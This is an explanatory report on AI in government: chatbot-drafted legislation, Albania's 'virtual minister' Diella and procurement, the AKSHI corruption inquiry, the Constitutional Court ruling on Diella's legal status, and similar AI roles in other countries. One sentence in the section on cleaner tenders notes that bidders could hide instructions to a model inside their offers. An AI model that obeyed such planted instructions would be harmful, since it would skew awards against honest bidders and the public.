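In all these cases, one politician or a handful tried a chatbot on one text. Some governments now want to make AI drafting routine. The United Arab Emirates announced a Regulatory Intelligence Office in April 2025, as part of its plan to use AI in writing and amending laws. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. Albania's government has used AI to help bring the country's laws into line with those of the European Union, a requirement for membership.

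A plan to use AI is weak evidence of influence. Applying the tests requires at least a draft and the final rule, and preferably the prompt. But these planned uses differ widely in how much they would let an AI shape the rule.

Of these cases, Albania's leaves the fewest policy choices to the model. The model compares Albanian law with European law, and the EU has already settled the aim and most of the content. The most likely errors are overlooking a provision or mistranslating a term. These could matter a great deal to a company or a court, but they would be errors in carrying out the EU's decisions.

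The American plan leaves more room for a chatbot to influence the rules. An inspection interval or an exemption for small firms drafted by Gemini could become binding once officials approved it, without a vote in any legislature. Public comment is a safeguard, but it works best when a company or campaign group has a reason to read the details.

The Emirati plan could go furthest, because an AI system that recommends which laws to amend would help to set the aim of legislation, which ChatGPT did not do for any of the politicians above. The system would have influence only if ministers took up recommendations they had not already been considering, and the announcement of an office doesn't show how often they would.

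Speed also matters in all these plans, because if officials can produce drafts ten times as fast with the same number of lawyers to read them, each page gets less attention. Costa Rica's committee spent just over a year on one bill.

### How drafting gives influence

None of these systems could vote or sign anything, but a drafter has influence because other people start from the draft. Keeping a clause takes no effort, while changing it requires someone to notice it, write a replacement and persuade colleagues to adopt it.

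A law's definitions determine whom it covers. Finegold's bill applied to models with at least one billion parameters, the internal values that a model learns in training. That was already a low threshold in 2023, since OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had about 1.5 billion. A small company running a free model on its own computers would have had to register with the attorney general, as OpenAI would. Raising the threshold to a hundred billion would have taken a two-word amendment and greatly narrowed the bill's reach.

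Costa Rica's bill defines "algorithmic responsibility" as assigning responsibility to AI agents for the results of their decisions, and it defines an AI agent as a computer system. Read literally, this makes the software responsible for any damage, rather than the company that built or used it. The definition might have had no effect in the original bill, because Articles 3 to 18 never use the term. But the committee kept the definition in its own version, and a company's lawyer might one day use it to argue that the company isn't responsible.

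A model's defaults, its answers to whatever the prompt leaves open, work in a similar way, because people may discuss them as if somebody had proposed them. Porto Alegre's 30-day deadline began as a default. So did ARIA, the proposed AI regulator in Costa Rica, but the committee there had its own view of who should regulate AI and rejected ARIA.

Omissions are the hardest flaws to catch because reviewers tend to comment on what is in the text. ChatGPT's Costa Rican bill provided for fines without giving an amount or a maximum. It also referred to a "competent authority", to ARIA and to independent supervisory bodies without explaining whether these were the same. Had the bill passed in that form, officials would probably have had to fill the gaps later by writing detailed rules, with less publicity. That would have moved decisions from the legislature to a ministry, though nobody had intended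 it.

### How much of this does review remove?

Bills pass through lawyers, committees and finally courts, and the evidence mostly supports the view that little of a chatbot's influence on the choices people care about survives all three. Costa Rica's committee replaced the regulator, the penalties and the approach to risk, which were the main political decisions in the bill. In Massachusetts, the committee turned direct duties on companies into subjects for a board to regulate.

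The reply is weaker for details that nobody disputes, because reviewers can each do their own job properly and still leave a clause that none of them has considered. Ministries and business groups look for provisions that affect them, so a wrong sentence about the constitution that costs nobody money can get past all of them. Porto Alegre's attorney considered whether the council had the power to pass the law, not whether 30 days was a sensible deadline.

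Courts review a law only after it has passed, and only when someone brings a case. A judge can strike down a provision that violates the constitution, but a badly chosen threshold is usually valid, and the judge has to apply it. If Arizona's definition turns out to be too narrow, a court can interpret it broadly, but only to a point. Beyond that, Kolodin or a colleague would have to write a new one.

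Human drafters also make bad choices that go unnoticed. But when a chatbot makes the choice, as with Porto Alegre's 30-day deadline, there may be nobody who can explain it, although the Arizona lawyers did know which clause to look at.

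## What has Albania's AI minister done?

Diella's documented work is helping people use e-Albania, the Albanian government's website for public services. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as the minister who would clean up public procurement, the state's buying of goods, works and services. By early December 2026 there was no public evidence that it had judged a bid or awarded a contract.

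### From website assistant to minister

Diella began as a chatbot on e-Albania, a public services portal that Albanians had already been using for years. Brojka (2026) reports in *AI in public Procurement*, a policy paper for the group European Movement Albania, that 95% of public services are available there. AKSHI, the agency that runs the government's computer systems, added Diella in January 2025 to guide users around the portal. According to 聯合新聞網's *「演算法不會收賄」阿爾巴尼亞首創AI部長打貪為何失靈？* (2026), an article from Taiwan, AKSHI developed Diella with Microsoft on the Azure cloud platform and connected it to OpenAI's language models. The avatar is a woman in traditional Albanian dress, with the face and voice of the actor Anila Bisha. According to DW, the German broadcaster, Bisha signed a one-year contract for a chatbot on e-Albania and later went to court over the minister.

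According to official figures from September 2025, Diella had by then helped to issue about 36,600 documents and provide nearly 1,000 services.

Rama announced his new cabinet, which included Diella, on 11 September 2025 and promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption" (Tirana Times, 2025). Early reports differed on what Diella's job would be. According to The Journal's *Albania appoints 'corruption-free' AI-generated 'minister' to oversee public tenders*, Diella would make all decisions on public tenders. bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* (2025) described its task as overseeing all procurement. Firstpost reported that responsibility for awarding tenders would pass "step-by-step" from the ministries to the AI.

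An overseer can flag a suspicious award and leave the decision to officials, whereas a system that makes the award commits public money. The Journal's version would have changed who decides, but the step-by-step plan left open whether or when that would happen.

Rama's earlier announcements already gave some reason to doubt the promise. Arab News' *Experts question Albania's AI-generated minister* lists some that had made headlines abroad. He had banned TikTok, but it remained easily accessible. A year after he announced a small sovereign state for the Bektashi, a Muslim order, there was little visible progress. He had also agreed to host camps for migrants intercepted at sea, but Italy had sent only a few dozen men there.

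### The speech to parliament

On 18 September parliament met to approve the cabinet, and the government played a recorded video of Diella on two large screens. The avatar said it was "not here to replace people, but to help them" (Fortune, 2025). It said it had no citizenship, but "no personal ambition or interests either", in Global Finance's translation. The speech also promised decisions free of prejudice, discrimination, favouritism, nepotism and corruption, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, a report in El País by the Spanish news agency EFE. Opposition members banged on their desks and shouted over Rama, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes, according to bne IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

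The video doesn't show what the software could do, because an animation studio could have made it without a language model. A recording also can't answer questions from the floor, which is a large part of a minister's work in parliament. The line about interests is fair for the software itself, but the people who configure it might have conflicts of interest, such as a relative who owns a construction firm.

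El País also reports that Diella has no ministry building, staff or budget of its own. A month after the speech, DW found that Diella was much the same on e-Albania as before, where it appeared as a smiling avatar that greeted users and gave simple answers.

### A tender, stage by stage

Suppose a ministry needs 500 laptops. Officials decide what to buy and set a maximum price. They write conditions for both the laptops and the kind of company that may bid. Companies submit offers, with documents proving, for example, that they have paid their taxes. A committee rejects the offers that don't meet the conditions, compares the rest and names a winner. Losing companies can appeal. The winner then delivers the laptops, and someone has to count them before the ministry pays.

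Officials can favour a company at any of these stages, so it matters which ones an AI handles. The promises in the table date from September 2025 to November 2026.

| Stage | What the government has promised | Documented use of Diella by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the purchase and the ceiling price | AI will analyse risk, though it isn't clear at which stages | None |
| Writing the conditions | AI will help to prepare documents | None |
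| Submitting bids | Diella will manage a virtual file on each business, which replaces the papers | None in tenders, though it helps people get documents on e-Albania |
| Choosing the winner | Diella will help to evaluate bids, and awards will gradually pass to it from the ministries | None |
| Appeals | Losing companies will be able to check the process by hand | None, and no specific role announced |
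| Delivery and payment | Perhaps covered by a general promise that Diella will help to monitor state purchases | None |

The Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) looked into Diella's role in September 2026 and found that it was still unclear what Diella did in tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Reida Kashta, who heads Albania's Public Procurement Agency, told BIRN that the project was still in development and that its technical specifications had only just been drafted. Specifications set out what software must do and are normally written before it is built, so on Kashta's account, the AI that was to decide tenders had not yet been built a year after Diella became a minister.

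This doesn't quite rule out that an official once ran a tender document through Diella. But the government had good reason to publicize a first tender, and Kashta would presumably have known about it.

On the four tests of influence, Rama set the aim for procurement, and there is no known AI output in any tender so far. Officials therefore had no known AI content to check or refuse, and there is no known award that would have gone to a different company without Diella.

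Diella does have a record on the portal. According to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, a video message of 17 November 2026 gave totals of over three million interactions and over 160,000 documents. If the two official document counts measure the same thing, the monthly average rose from about 4,600 before Diella's promotion to about 8,700 after it. The publicity may have brought in some of the users.

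People presumably find this useful, since they keep using it, but it gives Diella very little influence over policy. The law determines which people are entitled to a certificate, and the chatbot helps them find and request it. Most of them could probably have got the same certificate through the portal's menus. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, also points out that the experiment seemed remote from everyday life in rural areas with poor internet access.

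### A new model and a second AI

The November video introduced a new model of centralised procurement, in which one specialised body, the Centralised Purchasing Operator, buys on behalf of state institutions. According to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*, Rama said the 2027 budget would be the first to include the system. AI would analyse risk and prepare documents, and Diella would manage a file on each company, so companies would no longer have to gather papers for their bids.

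The company files are probably the part most likely to work, because they are close to what Diella already does on the portal. They could also remove a common pretext for rejecting bids, since a committee can hardly reject a company over a missing tax certificate that the state itself keeps on file. The files would not help if a tender set a condition that only one company could meet.

Albeu reported that Rama also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, which will "focus specifically on a range of procurement processes" while Diella oversees and administers procedures. It's hard to tell from this how the work will be divided between them. The government announced Gjoni before Diella had handled a tender, which fits Kashta's account of a project still at the design stage.

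More importantly, Rama said in the same speech that, contrary to what people had heard at the beginning, the process would "not be closed off on Diella's screen", and that anyone with concerns could follow it and check it manually. In September 2025, the attraction had been that an AI would leave officials no room for favouritism. Now Rama was also offering people the chance to check its work page by page.

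This is a better design, if the government carries it out, but how much better depends on what a losing company gets to see. To check an award, the company needs the conditions, the winner's offer, and the score for each offer with the reasons. If it sees only its own score, it can't tell whether the winner deserved to win. A company that finds a problem would still have to convince an appeals body or a court, because the right to inspect an award doesn't include the power to reject it.

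### When is AI supposed to enter procurement?

The current target for the system is autumn 2027. Delina Ibrahimaj, the minister for the economy and innovation, set it at the signing of an agreement with UNOPS, the United Nations office for project services, which will give the Centralised Purchasing Operator six months of technical support. The Media and Information Agency's announcement, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, gives the deadline as autumn of "next year". The announcement is undated, but its page carries the year 2026. Rama was also still talking about the system in the future tense in mid-November, when autumn 2026 was nearly over.

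Ibrahimaj aims to include AI in procurement to make it more automatic, cheaper and more transparent. That could mean anything from filling in forms to choosing winners. The government could meet this aim by using AI only for the company files and leaving every award to a human committee.

### The 83 parliamentary assistants

The government also planned AI assistants, often described as Diella's "children", for 83 members of parliament. According to the Canadian law firm McCarthy Tétrault, each assistant would transcribe parliamentary sessions, brief its member on proceedings they had missed, suggest responses during debates and help with European Union law. The government expected the assistants to be working by the end of 2026. With less than four weeks left in the year, there seems to be no public report of any member using one.

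Rama's Socialist Party won 83 of the 140 seats in Albania's parliament in May 2025. The 83 assistants therefore appear to have been for the governing party's own members.

If the assistants for members of parliament ever arrive, they could have more influence than the chatbot on the portal. Members who read a transcript still make up their own minds, but they might copy a reply suggested during a debate straight into a speech. If AKSHI ran the assistants, as it runs Diella, the suggestions would come from a system under the prime minister's authority. The assistants might still change little, because parties everywhere give their members talking points.

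### The investigation of AKSHI

In December 2025, three months after the speech to parliament, Albania's special prosecutors for corruption and organised crime, known as SPAK, accused AKSHI's leaders of rigging tenders. A court put the director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, under house arrest. Politiko's *A criminal group at the head of the AKSHI* reports that the prosecutors accused eight people in all. Tirana Times' *A Structured Criminal Group Inside a National Security Institution* (2025) reports that the prosecutors allege the two officials worked with criminal intermediaries and members of the police to control tenders and intimidate people. Asked about the affair, Rama said that "we have to wait and see", according to the Kosovo newspaper Koha.

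The inquiry covers 19 procurement procedures with a combined budget of about €59 million, according to *Σκάνδαλο στην Αλβανία* on the Greek site Newsit. Much of the other information about it comes from the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of journalists, as summarised by bne IntelliNews. Prosecutors accuse officials of taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect that kidnappers threatened to kill a technology entrepreneur in 2025 unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders.

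NOA's *Dosja e AKSHI-t* (2026) describes how the rigging allegedly worked. Daniel Shima, a witness who took an active part in the procedures, told investigators that the outcomes were fixed in advance and that the evaluation committees followed orders from Karçanaj and Delibashi. Investigators found unfair conditions, manipulated ceiling prices and companies that took part only to make the competition look real. In some tenders, bidders needed a security certificate because of a classified area called "Data-Center", even when the law didn't justify it. Investigators suspect that AKSHI used this requirement to keep unwanted companies out.

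The authorities have frozen more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash. By August 2026 prosecutors had charged Karçanaj, Delibashi and two owners of technology companies, but had not indicted any of them. No court had convicted anyone as of early September, according to 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, an Albanian summary of the OCCRP investigation. Police arrested the businessman Ergys Agasi, one of the alleged organisers, on 26 August after he had spent months on the run. He denies the charges through his lawyer. In September a court suspended the head of Albania's intelligence service, Vlora Hyseni, and put her under house arrest as part of the inquiry.

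The High Court replaced Karçanaj's house arrest with a ban on leaving the country and a duty to report to the judicial police twice a month, Gazeta Shqip's *Mirlinda Karçanaj shkon në SPAK* reported on 6 October. According to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*, she was still reporting in November and was accused of violating equal treatment in tenders and belonging to a structured criminal group.

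bne IntelliNews reports that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, and El País says there is no sign that anyone used Diella for irregularities. Diella had no part in those tenders, so the case isn't evidence that it is corrupt or that it failed. But if the allegations are true, the people in charge of the state's anti-corruption software were rigging tenders while they built it.

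### Can AI make tenders cleaner?

One argument for the project is that standardised, automated procedures would leave officials less discretion and weaken networks of patronage, as McGill International Review's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* explains. The review quotes Andi Hoxhaj, an expert on corruption at King's College London, who thinks Diella is worth exploring if it could serve that goal. In the AKSHI case, if committee members picked winners on their director's orders, as alleged, software that compared each offer with the published conditions would have left the director with fewer people to instruct.

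The second argument is that software can keep a record of each step. DESIblitz quotes Enio Kaso, AKSHI's director of AI, as saying that the "one key objective" is to make everything as transparent and explainable as possible. A log could show that somebody raised a tender's ceiling price an hour before publication, and which account they used. Software could also search thousands of old tenders for companies that keep bidding and always lose to the same rival. That would be a sensible use of AI for risk analysis, though it wouldn't require an avatar or a cabinet post.

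Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030. The EU wants cleaner procurement, and the European Commission's annual reports on Albania keep raising irregularities in it. EUISS (2025), a report by the EU's Institute for Security Studies, notes an expectation that AI will help Albania to join. The prospect of membership gives the government a motive to finish the procurement project, and also to appear active.

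Critics reply that control rests with whoever runs the system. Suppose a director wants a particular company to win the contract for those 500 laptops. She requires bidders to hold a certificate that only that company and a friendly rival have. The AI reads every offer, correctly finds that the cheapest bidder lacks the certificate, and rejects it. The log accurately records every step. The director's chosen company wins, and the award looks more honest than if a committee of her subordinates had made it.

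The certificate for "Data-Center" was allegedly a trick of this kind, and an AI that only evaluated bids would have enforced it. To prevent that, the system or somebody independent would have to question the conditions themselves. But Diella is run by AKSHI, an office under the prime minister's authority, as Tirana Times notes.

AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* argues that Diella could allow corruption on a new scale, and notes that the government has not published how the software will work. The worry about scale is reasonable, because someone who wants to fix tenders across a dozen ministries now has to win over a dozen committees, while one person with access to a central system's settings might be able to fix them all. But one system is easier to inspect than a dozen committees, provided that outsiders can see how it works. Georg Neumann of the Open Contracting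 Partnership, which campaigns for open procurement, told DESIblitz that there had been "very little transparency" about what the AI was presenting.

A language model could misread an offer or invent a document that isn't there. A bidder could also hide instructions to the model in an offer, which is a known way to manipulate such systems. If people checked the results manually, they would catch some of these problems.

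Hoxhaj gave a guarded defence after the arrests, according to Alfapress's retelling of a January 2026 *New York Times* report. He understood the scepticism, but noted that the government had not interfered in the investigation and took the exposure as a sign that the government accepts that corruption exists. This is a fair point in the government's favour but a weaker one in Diella's, because prosecutors uncovered the alleged scheme by ordinary investigation.

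The case also exposes a gap in Rama's plan for manual checks, which relies on losing companies to complain. The alleged kidnapping targeted a man who had complained more than a dozen times, and evaluation software doesn't protect someone in that position. If the government published the offers and scores, journalists and researchers could check them too, and there would be less to gain from silencing one competitor.

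Aranita Brahaj, who heads the Albanian Institute of Science, told 聯合新聞網 that AI can't be called a solution until the legal, institutional and technical framework is ready, and that Albania needs new methods to judge whether such a system works. Some fairly obvious measures, compared before and after the system is introduced, are how many companies bid for each contract, how often there is only one bidder and how far the winning price falls below the ceiling. Nobody can make that comparison for Diella yet. If the autumn 2027 target holds, the first useful figures will probably come in 2028.

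## Can an AI legally be a minister?

An AI almost certainly cannot be a minister under current Albanian law. Edi Rama called Diella a minister, but President Bajram Begaj never appointed it as one. In October 2026 the Constitutional Court rejected the opposition's challenge, partly because it found no minister whose appointment it could review. Two judges disagreed and wanted to strike the virtual minister from the president's decrees.

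### What the president signed

Begaj signed decree no. 331, which appointed Rama as prime minister, on 12 September 2025, the day after Rama presented Diella to his party. Article 2 also gives Rama "responsibility for the creation and functioning of the Virtual Minister of Artificial Intelligence", as translated in Naharnet's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption*. According to Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?*, the president's office explained that this article assigned the prime minister a specific function that the Socialist Party, as winner of the election, had proposed. Decree no. 333, of 15 September, appointed the Council of Ministers, Albania's cabinet, and repeats the clause about Rama.

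Diella was not among the 16 ministers Begaj appointed that day, according to Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*. The Albanian Government reported that the new ministers put a hand on the constitution and swore to do their duty as "a member of the Council of Ministers". The government's list mentions Diella only in the entry for Rama. When journalists asked Begaj whether the arrangement violated the constitution, he avoided calling Diella's role a ministerial post, The Denver Gazette reported.

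Translation added to the confusion. The decrees have "virtual minister" in Albanian, but the government's English page has "virtual Ministry". Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister* described the decrees as creating a virtual ministry headed by an AI. The court later ruled out both versions.

In its coverage of Diella, DW asked in October 2025 what happens to responsibility "when power has no human face". The decrees partly answer this by making Rama responsible for setting up and running the system, but they do not mention its decisions. If Diella wrongly rejected the cheapest offer in a tender for laptops, Rama would have to answer for putting a faulty system into service. The decrees don't settle whether he or the ministry buying the laptops would answer for the lost contract.

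### The opposition's challenge

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the main opposition, the Democratic Party, asked the Constitutional Court to annul the clause in both decrees. Gazment Bardhi, who leads the party's group in parliament, and the lawyer Marash Logu represented them. They argued that the president had exceeded his powers by creating a new ministerial structure and by giving the prime minister a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or statute. They also argued that the president had upset the separation of powers and bypassed the rules for appointing ministers.

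Bardhi dismissed Diella as propaganda to cover up the administration's failings, according to StartMag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI, ended up*. But the opposition said it objected to giving public tasks to a system that can't take responsibility for its choices, not to the technology itself.

The judges examined the case on 26 May 2026, using only written documents. The court ruled on 8 October, although StartMag had expected a ruling on 2 June, and published its full reasons on 9 November.

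### Why the court rejected the case

Article 131 of the constitution lists the kinds of case that the Constitutional Court may hear. The court considered three of them, under letters c, ç and e of the article's first paragraph, according to its notice as reproduced in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026).

Under letter c, the court can review whether a general rule made by a national or local authority is constitutional, even if the rule has not yet harmed anyone. A decree allowing any future prime minister to set up virtual ministers would have been a general rule. Begaj's clause applies only to Rama, in the government he was then forming. The court concluded that the clause could have a legal effect on him individually, but that it laid down no general rule and did not by itself create new powers or structures.

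Under letter ç, the court settles disputes over powers between branches of the state. The deputies came closer to a valid application on this ground. The court reasoned that such a dispute can exist if one institution has affected another's constitutional powers, even if the institutions don't say that they are in conflict. But the applicant must be a party to the dispute or directly harmed by it. A fifth of the members of parliament (28 of 140) may bring some kinds of case before the court. The 39 deputies in this case had not identified any power of their own that the president had taken, according to Radio Nacional (2026).

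The powers Begaj had allegedly invaded belonged to the prime minister, the Council of Ministers and parliament. Rama is prime minister and heads the Council, and his party has a majority in parliament. So the institutions that might have had the right to complain on this ground were controlled by people who wanted Diella, and those who objected had no such right.

Letter e lets the court review whether someone may hold a constitutional office such as minister, whether the office is compatible with their other positions, and whether their election was valid. The court found that the decrees, whatever terms they used, did not involve an actual official whose eligibility it could examine.

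So the court never decided whether Begaj was entitled to put the clause in his decrees. *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* quotes the judgment as finding no room to examine the merits of the deputies' claims.

### What Diella is in law

The court explained that there was no official to review because the decrees had not appointed Diella to the Council of Ministers or any other constitutional office, and because Diella is an AI platform without legal personality.

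Legal personality is the capacity to have one's own rights and duties, for example to own property, sign a contract or be sued. Human beings and companies both have it. According to the passages in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale*, the court called the virtual minister, Diella, a program that has no physical form, does not represent a real human being with legal capacity and cannot act independently. The constitution's rules on who may be a minister therefore do not apply to it. The court added that Diella is not a ministry either, because a ministry has an organisation, its own assets and legal responsibility for its acts.

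More capable software wouldn't change this. A program that ran an entire tender unsupervised would still have no money to pay damages, and a company it had wronged would have to sue somebody else. Parliament might conceivably give an AI legal personality by statute, as the law does for companies, but that would hardly make it eligible to be a minister, since companies aren't considered eligible either.

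The court also described Diella as an instrument for processing procurement data faster and more efficiently to prevent unlawful acts, which is what the government plans for Diella rather than what Diella has done so far.

### The court's conditions for using AI

The judgment also discusses the use of AI by public authorities in general. The court wrote that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, because such powers come from the constitution and statute and belong to the institutions and officials who hold them. It then named several safeguards, which Radio Nacional lists most fully. The illustrative examples in the right-hand column do not come from the judgment.

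| What the court requires | What it could mean in a tender |
|---|---|
| A clear and foreseeable legal framework, above all where results may affect people's rights, duties or legal interests | Companies can look up what the software will do before they bid |
| Human and institutional supervision | An official examines the ranking of bids and can reject it |
| Cybersecurity | A bidder can't get in and read a rival's price |
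| Protection of personal data | The system uses the home address on a director's tax record only for purposes the law allows |
| No discrimination, and prevention of algorithmic bias | The software doesn't mark down new companies because past winners were mostly old ones |
| A way to suspend the system if someone may have manipulated or compromised its data | The buyer stops the tender and goes back to a human committee |
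| Responsibility stays with the institution or official who has the power by law | A losing company brings its appeal against the buyer, who can't blame the software |

The last condition fills the gap the decrees left. Rama is responsible for Diella as a system, and whichever official or institution has the legal power to award the laptop contract is responsible for the award.

An official who approves the software's recommendations without opening the files is still responsible for them. The court's requirement of human supervision is meant to prevent approval without review, but as far as published accounts show, the court did not specify how thorough the supervision must be.

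### Which statements decided the case?

The court rejected the request on three findings about jurisdiction: the clause was not a general rule, the deputies were the wrong applicants for a dispute over powers, and there was no official to review. The third finding depends on the court's finding that Diella was never appointed to the cabinet. The court also made general remarks about transferring public powers, safeguards and responsibility, but it could have rejected the request without them.

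One judge agreed with the result but would have kept only the first finding. In a separate opinion, which Radio Nacional summarises, the judge argued that this finding was enough and that the deputies had never asked for a ruling on disputed powers or eligibility. Courts may choose which law applies to a request, but in the judge's view they may not change what the request is about. The judge also worried that someone who later raises one of these questions in earnest might be turned away, because a court normally refuses to hear a matter it has already decided.

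The remarks may still be the most useful part of the judgment. The court noted that it had never taken a position on AI before, so officials and lower courts have little other guidance. If a ministry ever announces that Diella has awarded a contract, the losing bidder's lawyer will surely cite the remarks.

### The case for the dissent

The two dissenting judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, thought that the court should have examined the deputies' complaint and annulled the clauses. They held that a minister must be a human being who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. They also thought that presenting Diella as a minister conflicted with the laws on how the state administration and the Council of Ministers are organised, and they rejected the idea that it was merely a political choice or a matter of image.

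The case of Belinda Balluku, Rama's deputy prime minister and infrastructure minister, shows what this responsibility involves. Prosecutors accused her of interfering in tenders, which she denies, and a special court suspended her from office. Rama asked the Constitutional Court to lift the suspension, but the request failed in February 2026 because the judges split four to four, according to Java News' *Vendimmarrja e çështjes Balluku* (2026). In the same decision, the court stressed that ministers are subject to the law and can be held legally responsible if they break it. Switching Diella off would penalise nobody, because Diella, unlike Balluku, has no career or reputation to lose.

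The dissenters also have a strong argument on eligibility. If Begaj had appointed a human who did not meet the constitution's requirements, the court could have reviewed the appointment. Diella falls so far short of those requirements that the majority found nothing to review. This reasoning gives an appointee's title more protection from legal challenge when the appointee is less like a minister.

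A defender of the dissent could add that words in a presidential decree should mean something, because the president's signature gives a title an authority that a party speech does not. On this view, if "minister" had no legal meaning in the clause, annulling it would not have harmed the government and would have made clear to the public that Albania had no AI minister. If the word did have legal meaning, the court should have asked whether the constitution allowed it.

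The majority can reply that Begaj named 16 ministers, left Diella out, and gave a duty to Rama but no powers to the software. Courts normally deal with legal effects, and a title without powers has few. Annulment would also have been an odd way to secure accountability, since the deputies were challenging the one clause that makes a named person responsible for Diella.

The majority seems to have the better reading of the decrees. But the dissenters identified a real problem, which is that the government can present software to citizens as a minister in an official document, and objectors appear to have no way to stop it. None of the judges is known to have thought that an AI could do a minister's job.

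### Did the court uphold the appointment?

News reports of the ruling differed on what it meant. Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026) emphasised that the decrees remain in force. Tv Klan's *Gjykata Kushtetuese publikon vendimin e arsyetuar për ministren virtuale "Diella"* (2026) reported that Diella's appointment also remains in force. But *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke*, from the Bosnian Serb broadcaster ATV, reported that the court had found only that it lacked jurisdiction and had not confirmed the appointment as constitutional.

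ATV's report came closest to the ruling. The decrees do stand, but the court can't have upheld Diella's appointment, because it found that no appointment took place. The court's full reasons, published a month after ATV's report, go beyond a lack of jurisdiction. The court left Diella's title alone but found that Diella has none of the legal features of a minister or a ministry.

This was at most a minor defeat for Rama, who can go on calling Diella a minister. In February 2026 its picture was in the first row of the cabinet list on the government's website, next to his own and Balluku's, according to Radio Nacional's *Ankesa për Diellan, Gjykata rrëzon kërkesën e aktores Anila Bisha*. He can also use it to help officials with tenders. But if courts follow the general remarks, the government can't hand over the award of contracts to Diella step by step, as it first planned, because an official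 will still have to make each award and answer for it.

### Anila Bisha's lawsuit

Diella also faces a legal problem unrelated to the constitution. Anila Bisha, the actor who lent it her face and voice, says she never agreed to play a minister. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that Bisha signed a contract in December 2024 allowing the e-Albania chatbot to use her image and voice for one year. She learned of Diella's promotion while watching Rama present his cabinet on television.

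The actress Anila Bisha at first called her experience with AKSHI excellent, in a television interview that NOA's *Aktorja Anila Bisha padit Këshillin e Ministrave dhe AKSHI-n për ‘Diellën’* (2026) reproduces. She had recorded five hours of text for the portal. Asked whether anyone had paid her for the minister, she answered, "Not yet." Later, strangers began to call her "Minister Diella", and she received abuse online and unwelcome attention in the street. She said that people who dislike the prime minister now hated her too.

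Her friendly remarks may be used against her in court, but she could take the surprise in good humour without consenting to it. In the same interview, she also said that her contract was for the portal and ran until December 2025, which supports her case.

In February 2026 she sued the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, Rama and the private company that helped make the avatar, seeking €1 million in damages. Elton Peppo, a law professor at the University of Tirana, told Shehu that the case is mainly about personal data. Under Albanian law a person's face and voice are personal data, and using them beyond the agreed purpose or period is a breach. That gives Bisha two arguments. Presenting Diella to parliament in September 2025 fell within the contract's period but, she says, outside its purpose. Since the end of 2025, even the portal would need a new agreement to keep using her face. The government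 says her claim has no basis.

Bisha also asked for the government to stop using her image while the case continued, but the Administrative Court in Tirana refused on 23 February. NOA's *Kërkoi 1 milion USD nga 'Diella' për përdorim imazhi* (2026) reports that the judge, Armand Shkurta, also rejected the claim for damages. The report about damages looks mistaken, because Radio Nacional describes only a refusal to suspend Diella until the court decided the main case, and StartMag still treated the dispute as undecided around early June. No judgment on the main claim seems to have become public by early December 2026.

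Diella is not a defendant and could not be, because it has no legal personality, although NOA describes Bisha's request as one against Diella. If Bisha wins, the defendants will have to pay, and the government may have to change Diella's face.

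## Where else has an AI been given a title, a seat or a candidacy?

On paper, Kazakhstan has gone further than Albania. Albania's Diella has a minister's title but no place in the cabinet. Since September 2025, a system called SKAI has had a seat on the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the fund that manages Kazakhstan's national companies, and the fund says SKAI can vote. Romania, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates have given AI systems more modest roles. People have also entered chatbots in elections in the United States, Britain and Colombia, and lost badly each time.

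### What a vote adds

Suppose a cabinet has to decide whether to close a rural hospital. If its AI is only a public face, the ministers decide, an official writes the announcement and an avatar reads it out. Replacing the avatar with a human newsreader would not change the decision. An AI with a seat but no vote contributes before the decision, perhaps by forecasting that closure would add ten minutes to the average ambulance journey. The ministers can ignore the forecast, but if they rely on it and it is wrong, the AI may have changed the outcome. An AI with a vote can also tip a close decision without convincing anyone in the room.

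An AI's vote can matter less than its advice. Samruk-Kazyna's board consists of seven people and SKAI, so SKAI's vote would matter mainly if the people split four to three, and then it could at most produce a tie. A briefing that all seven read beforehand could change several votes.

| System | What goes in | What comes out | Who acts on it | Decisions publicly traced to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
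| Victoria Shi, Ukraine | Statements by foreign ministry staff | A video of an avatar reading them | The public | None |
| ION, Romania | Comments from a website and social media | Summaries of the comments | The prime minister and ministers | None |
| National AI System, UAE | Not public in any detail | Analysis and advice | The cabinet, a ministerial council and the boards of state bodies | None |
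| SKAI, Kazakhstan | Board papers since 2008, laws and company data | Analysis, recommendations and, officially, a vote | The fund's board | None |

### Ukraine's spokesperson and Romania's adviser

Victoria Shi, the AI-generated spokesperson that Ukraine's foreign ministry presented in May 2024, is the easiest of these cases to judge. The ministry's press service said that real people would write and verify the statements and that AI helped only with the visual part, according to Panorama.am's *Ukraine unveils world's first AI-generated foreign ministry spokesperson* (2024). The AI therefore supplied none of the content. Even the title "spokesperson" overstates its role, since a human spokesperson takes questions from reporters.

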